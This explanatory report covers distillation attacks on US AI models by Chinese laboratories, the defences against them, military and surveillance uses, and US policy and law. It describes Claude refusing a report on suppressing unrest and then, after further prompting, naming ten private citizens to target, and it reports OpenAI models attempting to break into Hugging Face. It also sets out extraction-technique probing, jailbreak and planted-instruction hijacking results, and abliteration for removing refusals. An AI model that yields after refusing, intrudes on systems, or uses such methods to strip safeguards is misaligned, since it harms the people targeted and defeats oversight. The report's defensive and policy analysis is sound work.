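Sources disagree about how quickly providers can detect distillation attacks. Google reported in February 2026 that its systems had recognised an attack on Gemini's reasoning in real time and protected the traces. The attack involved 100,000 requests, according to Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security. Javaheri and colleagues think that providers probably recognise coordinated campaigns only in hindsight, and that the real-time defences now in use all work on single replies.

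Both accounts can be true. Google may not have needed to connect requests for Gemini's hidden reasoning to one another, because each is suspicious by itself, whereas a request to fix a program becomes suspicious only when someone links it to thousands of others, perhaps from accounts in several countries. Anthropic's figures fit the Oxford group's view. The company detected MiniMax's campaign while it was running, but counted more than 13 million exchanges, and Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

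Copiers also study the defences. Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Claude's defences stopped the vast majority. The laboratory then ran a larger campaign using the few techniques that had worked.

Even an accurate classifier can flag many honest customers, because they far outnumber copiers. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a copier, and the classifier flags 95% of copiers and 0.5% of everyone else. Among a million accounts, it would flag 950 copiers and 4,995 honest customers. A provider can reduce these errors by waiting for more evidence, but the copier collects data in the meantime. Anthropic's September report gives no error rate for its classifiers.

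Anthropic also asks account owners to prove their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from unsupported countries such as China, Russia and Iran, and it bans anyone who fails the check. An honest customer who is travelling may have to hand over identity documents but can keep the account. The check does less to stop resellers, who reportedly recruit people to pass it for them.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data copiers harvest by around 90 to 99%. A 90% cut would reduce Alibaba's peak of 3 million exchanges a day to 300,000, and a 99% cut would reduce it to 30,000. At 30,000 a day, a copier would need about three months to collect as many exchanges as Alibaba did on its peak day. Anthropic can measure only the copying it recognises, so the reduction would look larger than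 it is if copiers had found a better disguise or switched to buying transcripts.

### Secretly altered answers

In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that US companies go beyond blocks and bans and "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillation attempts, so that the copied text is worth less. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the agencies want companies to do this in high-confidence cases, without telling the user. The advisory's summary sets a lower bar, recommending it for "suspected" attempts.

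The secrecy is meant to keep attackers from learning which techniques have failed. The laboratory that tried 12,000 techniques could see which ones didn't work and drop them. If Claude had instead returned plausible but less useful reasoning, the laboratory might have trained on it for weeks.

A copier can test whether the model's answers have been degraded. For example, it could regularly send 200 questions with known answers, of which the model normally gets 90% right. Chance would move that score by about 2 points, so a fall to 80% would stand out. Each test would add very little to a campaign of millions of requests. The agencies say that the Chinese companies have sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) proposes a less visible defence that changes only a few influential parts of each trace. Any change that a copier's tests miss will also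 be hard for an honest reader to notice.

A customer who is wrongly banned knows about the ban and can appeal or go elsewhere, but one who secretly receives altered answers has no reason to do either. A programmer might spend days looking for a mistake that the provider put there on purpose, or never find it and pass the faulty code on to others. The provider would also be charging full price for a service it had deliberately made worse.

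Altering every reply to a copier's account can harm honest users even when the account is correctly identified, because resellers often mix a laboratory's requests with those of unrelated programmers and students. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded customers' requests to Claude, and those customers would receive the altered answers while believing that they came from a Chinese model.

How much harm an alteration does depends on its form, which the advisory's summary does not specify. A provider could shorten the reasoning summary and keep the answer correct, which would harm an innocent customer fairly little. Deliberate errors would be the worst choice on Jiang's evidence, because they hurt users far more than the student model. A laboratory that tests each program or checks each answer would discard many of these errors.

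Libon and colleagues argue that a weak defence can be worse than none, because a company or government that trusts it may neglect better ones.

### Sharing evidence between rivals

The agencies also want providers to compare their records, which competitors can do through the Frontier Model Forum. Its members signed an agreement in 2025 to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities, and its brief on distillation gives them a common list of extraction methods. A company could warn the others about an IP address, a payment pattern or a new prompt before the same copier reached them.

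US antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, makes companies cautious about going further. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google jointly refused to serve a rival AI company, the refusal could look like an illegal boycott. Sharing technical details of an attack carries less risk than agreeing on whom to ban, but the boundary between the two is uncertain. In April 2026 the White House promised to enable coordination between companies, though Lawfare described the actions it had committed to as underwhelming.

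The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is an existing model for such sharing, but it fits distillation only partly. It exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchanged information about threats, which it defined to exclude conduct that solely breaches consumer terms of service. Using stolen API keys or payment cards would probably qualify as a threat. Paying for subscriptions under employees' real names and training on the replies might not.

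Sharing lists of suspects between providers would also make mistakes more harmful to honest users. A programmer whom one provider bans by mistake can normally use another company's model the same day. If providers act on a shared list automatically, a single error could cut that programmer off from all of them.

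## Military and surveillance use

Besides lost revenue, Anthropic and US officials object to distillation on grounds of national security. In February 2026, Anthropic warned that foreign laboratories could build copied capabilities, without the original protections, into military, intelligence and surveillance systems. That argument depends on four premises:

1. A student model learns dangerous skills from its teacher, such as hacking or expertise useful for biological weapons.
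2. It does not learn the teacher's safeguards.
3. Chinese military, police or intelligence bodies use the resulting models.
4. Distillation gives those bodies something they could not get in another way.

Missing safeguards make little difference to a military that works closely with a laboratory, because it can have a model's refusals removed. They matter more when criminals download a published model, which they can do whether or not the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, also uses it.

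### Dangerous skills from harmless text

In September, Anthropic wrote that a model distilled from a frontier model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. Its explanation is that performance on nearly every task depends on general reasoning. Anthropic says the finding comes from its own research but gives no test scores and doesn't name the models, so outsiders cannot judge the size of the effect.

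*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) tests a narrower version of the claim. The researchers took open-weight models whose refusals had been removed and fine-tuned them on a frontier model's harmless answers about chemistry. They report that this partly circumvents the frontier model's safeguards, because the fine-tuned models also get better at hazardous chemistry. They also trained models on chemistry textbooks and on answers the open-weight model had written itself, which helps to separate the frontier model's contribution from the effect of extra chemistry training. The study doesn't test whether training on coding sessions, like those Alibaba allegedly copied, would improve a model's biology skills, and coding is much further from biology than harmless chemistry is from hazardous chemistry.

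Hacking is closer to what the laboratories copied. An agent that can understand unfamiliar code, find a bug and test a fix already has many of the skills needed to exploit the bug. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 for hacking skills in July 2026.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. At the most serious level, the attacker can run any code on the target. The other test is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

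| Model | ExploitBench score | Full exploits, out of 41 | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | 24% | 0 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 32% | 0 | 17 |
| Most capable US models, average | 76% | 20 | 28.5 |

The testers switched off the US providers' filters, so these scores measure what the models can do, not what a customer could get from them.

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best US models completed it in six and seven. If K3's true success rate is 10%, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. A single success is weak evidence for any particular rate, though, and the simulated network had no defenders to notice the failures. The security company Irregular also found K3 "substantially more reliable" over long attacks than earlier open-weight models in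 *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is weaker at hacking than at general tasks. Claude's filters block advanced requests about attacks, so a dataset copied from Claude would contain few examples of them. If so, K3 is evidence against the first premise, because copying Claude's general skills did not give K3 advanced hacking skills.

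Two results in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) fit this explanation poorly. First, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was less far behind US models in hacking than in overall ability. CAISI places it level with a US model from February 2026 in hacking, but with one from December 2025 overall. Second, K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, only slightly below the 38% that Claude Opus 4.8 scored with its filters off. K3's reasoning showed signs of influence from Opus 4.8, its suspected teacher, in the experiment by Panfilov and colleagues. K3 is far behind only the very strongest US models. Anthropic doesn't offer its own, Mythos, to the general public, and says it has seen no attempts to distil it.

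Zhipu's next model was much better at hacking. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in the company's own test, compared with 78.0% for Claude Mythos 5. Zhipu may have run the benchmark differently from CAISI, which could account for part of the jump. Anthropic says Zhipu had copied hacking solutions from a US model shortly before the release. Zhipu attributes the skills to more reinforcement learning and practice on longer, more diverse programming work, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. If the copying happened, it counts somewhat against Anthropic's broader claim, because a laboratory that could get strong hacking skills from general text would have less reason to collect hacking data separately.

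### Safeguards in Chinese models

Some of Claude's safeguards are filters and account checks that run on Anthropic's servers, so training another model on Claude's outputs does not copy them. Claude is also trained to refuse certain requests. A student model could learn this from examples of refusals, but whoever is distilling Claude has little reason to keep those examples, because they contain no solutions to imitate. The Frontier Model Forum writes that distilled models keep strong coding abilities but learn "little, if any" of the safety training, though its brief describes no experiment that measured this. Anthropic said in February that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" safeguards, and in September it said more firmly that safeguards "do not transfer".

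The student's developer can still add its own safeguards. In September 2025, CAISI published tests of three DeepSeek models. The most secure, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models.

Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as agents built on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. This weakness endangers the model's own users, including any Chinese ministry or army unit that deployed such an agent.

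CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, and its announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary saying that "American AI dominates". Some of CAISI's tests are private, so outsiders can't repeat them.

Zhipu's GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious purpose, even with a jailbreak. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on it. But when CAISI asked it to develop exploits as an agent, without an openly malicious purpose, it refused none of the ten tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did, though less often than other Chinese models. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop exploit development either.

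These tests support the claim that leading Chinese models have weaker safeguards, but they do not show that distillation caused the weakness. Anthropic accuses both DeepSeek and Zhipu of distilling Claude, so the difference between them suggests that a laboratory's own effort matters a good deal.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched in October 2026, by trying to limit the model's capabilities as well as the requests it would accept. The company removed cybersecurity data from the training text and the reinforcement learning environments, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, which cites Reuters. The aim was to reduce the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws while preserving its general programming skill.

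*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3 (47.7 of 57.2 points). One explanation is that hacking ability comes largely from general programming ability. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. If that explanation is right, it supports Anthropic's claim that dangerous skills can come from text that barely mentions them. The filter may also have missed some material. Because K3.1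 Pro is K3 with more training, filtering the new data would not remove what K3 had already learned.

Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing open weights that would extend the limit of hacking ability, InternetUA reports. It met that goal on its own test, where K3.1 Pro scored slightly below DeepSeek's open model but would have beaten it without the cuts. The cuts protect the public only a little, because an attacker can download DeepSeek's model instead.

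Filtering has one advantage over refusals when a company publishes its weights, because someone who downloads the model can remove refusals fairly easily but can't unlock knowledge it never had. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering text related to biological threats out of a model's early training, and found no damage to unrelated abilities. The method probably suits biology better than hacking, because a company can leave out specialised facts about pathogens more easily than it can separate knowledge of how to attack software from knowledge of how to write it.

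### Who uses the models

China's military-civil fusion policy encourages civilian companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cites a study of nearly 3,000 AI-related contracts of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The study found that the policy creates systematic pathways from commercial laboratories to military and intelligence uses. These pathways make it easier for copied skills to reach the PLA, but their existence does not establish that any particular skill has done so.

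The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, has documented dozens of PLA procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek models, according to Just Security. US officials also say that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The contracts are good evidence that the PLA wants such systems but weaker evidence that DeepSeek supplied them, because any contractor can download DeepSeek's weights. The contracts also do not establish that the finished systems worked or entered service.

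In October 2025, Reuters reported that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had unveiled a vehicle that used DeepSeek and could carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres per hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. These accounts do not establish that the PLA has fielded either system.

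PLA researchers also distil US models themselves. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found military researchers using outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train their own systems (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). The resulting models are small and specialised, and can run locally without the computing power a frontier model needs, according to *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026). Such models would suit vehicles or closed military networks.

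CNN Indonesia's *Latih Sistem Pertahanan, China Manfaatkan Model AI Amerika* (2026), which covers the same review, lists the National University of Defense Technology, PLA Unit 96941, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 among its keywords. Both models were among their makers' cheaper ones and had been far surpassed by 2026, so work based on them would not have needed access to frontier models. Papers and patents describe experiments and proposals, which do not show that a system has been fielded.

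A larger Reuters review of more than 300 documents followed in November. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), it mainly describes how distillation has spread into Chinese industry, with examples from Alibaba, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and a food-delivery company. These are civilian organisations, so the examples add little evidence of military use.

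Anthropic learned of other users by accident, because Moonshot and DeepSeek had allegedly forwarded their customers' requests to Claude. One user, who Anthropic thinks is probably affiliated with the PLA, gave an archive of surveillance footage of a single person to what appeared to be Kimi. The footage came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside PLA facilities and institutes of a state-owned electronics group. The user wanted to know whether the person was behaving abnormally.

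Engineers using DeepSeek were building a case-management system for a city's Public Security Bureau, the local police. They made a tool that uses a citizen's national identity number to compare that person's movements with police records. DeepSeek also passed on requests from a technician working with data from a Russian agency linked to the Ministry of Defence, along with valid login credentials for a government database.

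These cases are good evidence that military and police users choose Chinese models for sensitive work. But the requests Anthropic describes went to Claude, so they aren't evidence of how well Kimi or DeepSeek would have done the work. Anthropic doesn't say whether the police used the finished system.

### Getting the same help directly

If a Chinese military researcher can use Claude directly, a distilled copy may add little. Anthropic's case GTG-17002 is the clearest example of direct use. A user in China had Claude build about 16 software modules for electronic warfare, which includes detecting, jamming and deceiving an opponent's radar. The software calculated the coverage of radars and missile sites, ranked targets by value and vulnerability, and assigned jamming flights to them over multi-day campaigns.

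The user went through 12 versions of the suite. Partway through, the default scenario changed to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, an early-warning radar, major air bases and batteries of Patriot and Tien Kung air-defence missiles. Anthropic found links to Chinese research institutions, including the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, and believes the user was a defence researcher. It doesn't report that anyone deployed the software.

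The user also ran another model on an internal network and set it up to call the suite as a tool. Anthropic doesn't name this model or say what it did. It would make sense to have Claude write the code, which need not contain secrets, and to keep the real data on the internal network with the other model. Banning the user's accounts would not shut down that model.

Chinese security agencies have also used Claude directly. In case GTG-14021, Anthropic describes a city's cyber police unit that used Claude Code to query a government surveillance database and write daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. A local state security bureau used Claude for daily briefings on dissidents abroad and wrote a manual so that colleagues could do the same. Claude refused to write one weekly report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens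 to target.

The table lists the Chinese cases from Anthropic's September report that bear most directly on military and police use.

| Work | Model the user chose | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing footage of one person in Chengdu | Kimi (forwarded to Claude) | Real footage, result unknown |
| Police case-management system | DeepSeek (forwarded to Claude) | Under construction |
| Cyber police monitoring of online opinion | Claude | Daily reports |
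| State security briefings on dissidents | Claude | Daily briefings |
| Electronic warfare and air-defence suppression | Claude and a self-hosted model | 12 versions, no reported fielding |
| Aiming and timing system for an anti-torpedo weapon | Claude | Specification, a proposal of over 200 pages and some code |

Both cases of routine daily use involved Claude itself rather than a distilled model. This is partly because the evidence comes from Anthropic, which can't see what a police department does with DeepSeek on its own servers.

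A model that runs on the user's own computers has advantages over Claude because Anthropic cannot read its requests, refuse them or close the account. Anthropic describes a case from Mali in which a contractor used Claude to design a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform runs entirely on local models, so banning the contractor did not affect it. Distillation can improve the local models available for such systems, but any good open-weight model offers the same secrecy.

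### US models that anyone can download

Some of those open-weight models are American. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, including some from the Academy of Military Sciences, had used Meta's Llama to build ChatBIT, a military question-answering model. Meta's terms forbade military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce them once the researchers had downloaded the model.

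OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Before the release, researchers fine-tuned them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) found that this improved performance, especially in biology, but that the fine-tuned models still scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on average. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the larger gpt-oss model on most biology tests. A military user who wanted a local model at that time could choose from several free ones of similar ability.

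By mid-2026, the best open-weight models came from China. CAISI judged Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it was released. If distillation helped Zhipu achieve this, it gave Chinese agencies a better local model than any American company had released with open weights. The size of that gain depends on how good GLM-5.2 would have been without distillation, which nobody outside Zhipu can measure.

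The benefit of distillation is best measured by how much sooner a capable model becomes available. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI found that open-weight models had been catching up in hacking. The Decoder reports that the institute estimates the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the US frontier in general ability, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. If Chinese models would be a year behind without distillation, a police department that summarises social media posts or matches identity numbers would hardly notice the difference, since older models can do both. A hacking unit might gain a good deal from a newer model, which could find flaws that defenders have not yet fixed.

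The public evidence therefore makes the fourth premise least plausible for surveillance and routine military paperwork, and more plausible for hacking. Even for hacking, no public case involves a Chinese agency carrying out an attack with a skill that its model demonstrably learned through distillation.

### When the weights are public

Publishing a model's weights matters more for other users than for the PLA, because a laboratory under Chinese jurisdiction can give the PLA its model privately. Once the weights are public, criminals and other governments can run the model without an account, and nobody can withdraw the copies. UK AISI calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted by The Decoder. If the model learned some of its skills from Claude, people whom Anthropic would never have accepted as customers have access to capabilities that came from Claude.

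Zhipu acknowledged the risk when it launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and limited the most sensitive functions to approved partners. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that its protections included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the effect of the training is built into the weights. A user who runs GLM-5.3 at home doesn't have to install the screening or monitoring, and can remove the refusals with abliteration, a technique that suppresses the internal signal that leads a model to refuse. Abliteration also works on American open-weight models.

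Publishing model weights also helps defenders. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own servers because Zhipu had released the weights. Zhipu says it has recorded 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux, and the projects' maintainers can now fix them. The Decoder reports that when OpenAI's models tried to break into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend them off.

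In October 2026, the Chinese government proposed banning the export of AI technology that generates or mutates malware and restricting tools that find software flaws automatically, according to InternetUA. The proposal cites the danger to critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core state systems. Such rules would be hard to reconcile with Moonshot's plan to publish the weights of K3.1 Pro by 4 November, since anyone abroad could then download them.

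## The US government's response and the objections to it

By early December 2026, the US government had called adversarial distillation a threat to national security, warned other governments about it and named six Chinese companies. It does not appear to have punished any laboratory for the practice. The only new rule with legal force restricts access to advanced chips, and the Commerce Department did not mention distillation in its announcement of that rule.

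### The White House memo and the warnings abroad

Michael Kratsios set out the White House position on 23 April 2026 in NSTM-4, a memo to the heads of federal departments and agencies. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* lists four government commitments: to tell US AI companies who is copying their models and how, to help the companies coordinate, to develop good defensive practices with them, and to explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

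Kratsios conceded that copied models do not fully match the originals, but objected that they perform about as well on selected benchmarks and cost less. He also warned that copying can remove guardrails meant to keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

NSTM-4 forbids nothing and sets no penalties. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the US think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), criticises the White House for not naming the legal powers it would use. It also points out that NSTM-4 leaves out chips, both those sold to China and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. The vague wording may have been deliberate, because President Trump was due in Beijing three weeks later to seek economic concessions. Just Security sees an advantage in vagueness, because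 a president can bargain with an optional penalty.

The day after the memo, the State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message and told US diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic had accused in February. Foreign help matters because much of the access to the models runs through other countries (Moonshot's fraudulent accounts, for instance, mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan), but a warning does not oblige any government to act.

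### The House bill, section by section

The most detailed proposal is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later. Huizenga's original text gave much of the work to the State Department, but the committee moved that work to the Commerce Department. The bill was still not law in mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it.

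In section 2 of the bill, Congress would declare that training on a closed model's outputs is a legitimate research method if it complies with the owner's terms.

Section 3 defines a "model extraction attack" as extracting a closed US model's capabilities without authorisation in order to build or improve another model. The requests must also do at least one of the following:

- get around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
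- use false or unauthorised credentials
- break terms that forbid training another model on the outputs

Officials may infer the purpose of the requests from their volume and timing, coordination between accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic used the same kinds of evidence against MiniMax.

Breaking the terms is enough to meet the definition, which requires neither secrecy nor scale. A student in Shanghai or Paris who openly breaks them to fine-tune a small model could count as an attacker. An American student who did the same could not, because the bill covers only foreign persons.

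Unnamed critics quoted in 何 (2026), *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, object that terms of service are private contracts that vary between companies and change often. They would have the bill require deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. That requirement would spare both students and still cover most of the campaigns Anthropic describes.

Section 3 also defines "fraudulent account network providers" as foreign businesses that knowingly give people in China or another country of concern access to models that the owner does not offer there. This definition covers a transfer station even if all its customers are ordinary programmers. The bill exempts services that only disguise a user's location to allow free expression online. A laboratory that buys transcripts, as SenseTime allegedly did, may not meet the definition of an attacker, because it does not query the model to produce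 them.

Section 4 gives the government 180 days to work out who has carried out attacks, how they did it and whether their governments gave them material assistance. It would report to Congress 30 days later and update the report annually for three years. The government would also publish defensive guidance, open a confidential channel for AI companies to report attacks, and name the attackers on a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List".

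Just Security expects this work to show how much each laboratory depends on distillation, which it says the public record does not yet establish. That would be valuable, but the bill calls for information about the attackers' methods and the consequences of successful attacks, not explicitly about this dependence. It also forbids the government to publish an AI company's confidential information without permission, so the government could repeat an accusation in its list without publishing the supporting records. The critics in 何's article want a public summary of the evidence for each name on the list.

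Under Section 5, a committee of officials would vote on whether to add attackers, account providers and companies at least half-owned by them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of firms that need a licence to receive US goods. The president could also freeze their US property and ban transactions with them, but would not have to.

Huizenga's text requires an Entity List vote only on attacks that happen after the government finishes its first assessment. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and officials used all the time allowed, they would finish the assessment on 30 June and vote by 30 July, so the vote would cover only one month of attacks. The public list covers attacks in the past year, so it would exclude MiniMax's campaign, which Anthropic reported in February 2026. The power to freeze property has no such time limit, and the Commerce Department can already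 add companies to the Entity List without the bill.

In October, a bipartisan group in Congress proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology write federal guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had also tried to put an antitrust exemption for AI companies into the annual defence bill. The Law Reform Institute, where Just Security's author works, has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for a quicker remedy, a statement like the one they issued in 2014, which assured companies that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information did not raise antitrust concerns.

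### What the agencies said about Beijing

In a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI officially attributed adversarial distillation to specific companies. Accusations had previously come mostly from the private sector. The advisory has no legal force and no direct effect on the companies it names. It could still help officials argue for sanctions later, because intelligence agencies can draw on sources that Anthropic and OpenAI don't have.

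The agencies wrote that the six companies had acted "likely with Chinese government" awareness, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). This claim is cautious because a government can know what a company is doing without ordering, funding or helping it, and the agencies called even awareness only likely. H.R. 8283 would require officials to answer the harder question of whether there was material assistance.

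### Laboratories on the Entity List

Two of the laboratories accused of distillation were already on the Entity List. The Commerce Department added SenseTime in October 2019 over the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. The department does not appear to have listed any laboratory for distillation, and Hansen was still calling for such listings in November.

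Zhipu's case weakens the argument for using the list as a deterrent. According to Anthropic, Zhipu extracted reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 in June 2026, after 17 months on the list. A listing restricts what suppliers may ship to Zhipu, but it does not stop a reseller from forwarding Zhipu's requests to Claude. Supporters could answer that Zhipu had no reason to stop distilling, because it was listed for something else and stopping would not have removed it from the list.

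On 23 November, the department listed Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* that the stated reason was the risk of advanced chips reaching unauthorised users. In June 2024, Apex had paid up to $474 million in advance to Megaspeed, which rents out computing power, and Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will challenge the listing. Megaspeed also denies wrongdoing.

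In June, the Defense Department added Alibaba to its separate list of Chinese military companies. Being on that list mainly affects defence contracts and a company's reputation, and does not trigger the Entity List's licence requirement.

### The November rule on rented chips

Chinese companies can avoid the US ban on shipping them advanced chips by renting the chips in another country. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in July, Kratsios said Moonshot had trained models on servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, either newly acquired or accessed through Thailand. In May, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had reminded exporters that they needed a licence to supply such chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad. But BIS let data centres keep using chips they had already received without a licence, according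 to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

The new rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Subsidiaries of those companies count too, wherever they are.

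The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the threshold corresponds to

12,000,000 / (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758 chips

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which run at the same speed, so the limit is a little over a third of that cluster. Data centres that already exceed the limit must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is headquartered in the US.

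BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. The rule also addresses one of the gaps that IAPS found in NSTM-4, because a laboratory needs chips to train a model on copied text. However, it applies equally to laboratories that have never copied anything. If Moonshot lost all its overseas computing, it could need a year or more between major releases instead of its usual six months, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

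The rule also abolished an export-control category that the Biden administration had created for AI model weights in January 2025. This makes little difference to distillation, which uses only a model's outputs.

### What law does a copier break?

Breach of contract is the easiest claim to make but among the hardest to collect on. Anthropic could sue a reseller for breaking Anthropic's terms, but it would have to identify the person behind a false name, prove its losses, and recover money in a country whose courts seldom enforce US judgments. A laboratory that bought transcripts from the reseller never accepted the terms.

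Whether access is fraudulent depends on how someone obtained it. Paying with a stolen card or using a stolen API key is a crime regardless of what the person asks Claude to do. Using a false name on a fully paid account is less clearly fraud, because the company received its full price. Breaking the terms of service is unlikely to be a computer crime by itself. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not cover people who misuse information they were entitled to access. Prosecutors have a stronger argument when someone evades a ban or an identity check.

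Copyright gives AI companies little protection for their models' answers. US copyright law protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), so text that a model writes by itself has no copyright. OpenAI and Anthropic also assign customers whatever rights they have in the outputs.

Trade secret law may fit better. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Taking it is illegal if the taker uses improper means, which US law defines to include misrepresentation but not reverse engineering. It is hard to argue that Claude's answers are secret, because Anthropic sells them to anyone it accepts as a customer. The argument is stronger for Claude's hidden reasoning traces, since Anthropic encrypts them and tries to stop people from extracting them.

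Collecting even public answers in bulk might count as trade secret misappropriation. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a competitor had used software to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website, and a federal appeals court held that this could be misappropriation even though anyone could look up a single quote. An AI company could argue the same about 151 million exchanges. However, the quotes came from an existing database, whereas Claude writes each answer on request, so a court might not accept the comparison.

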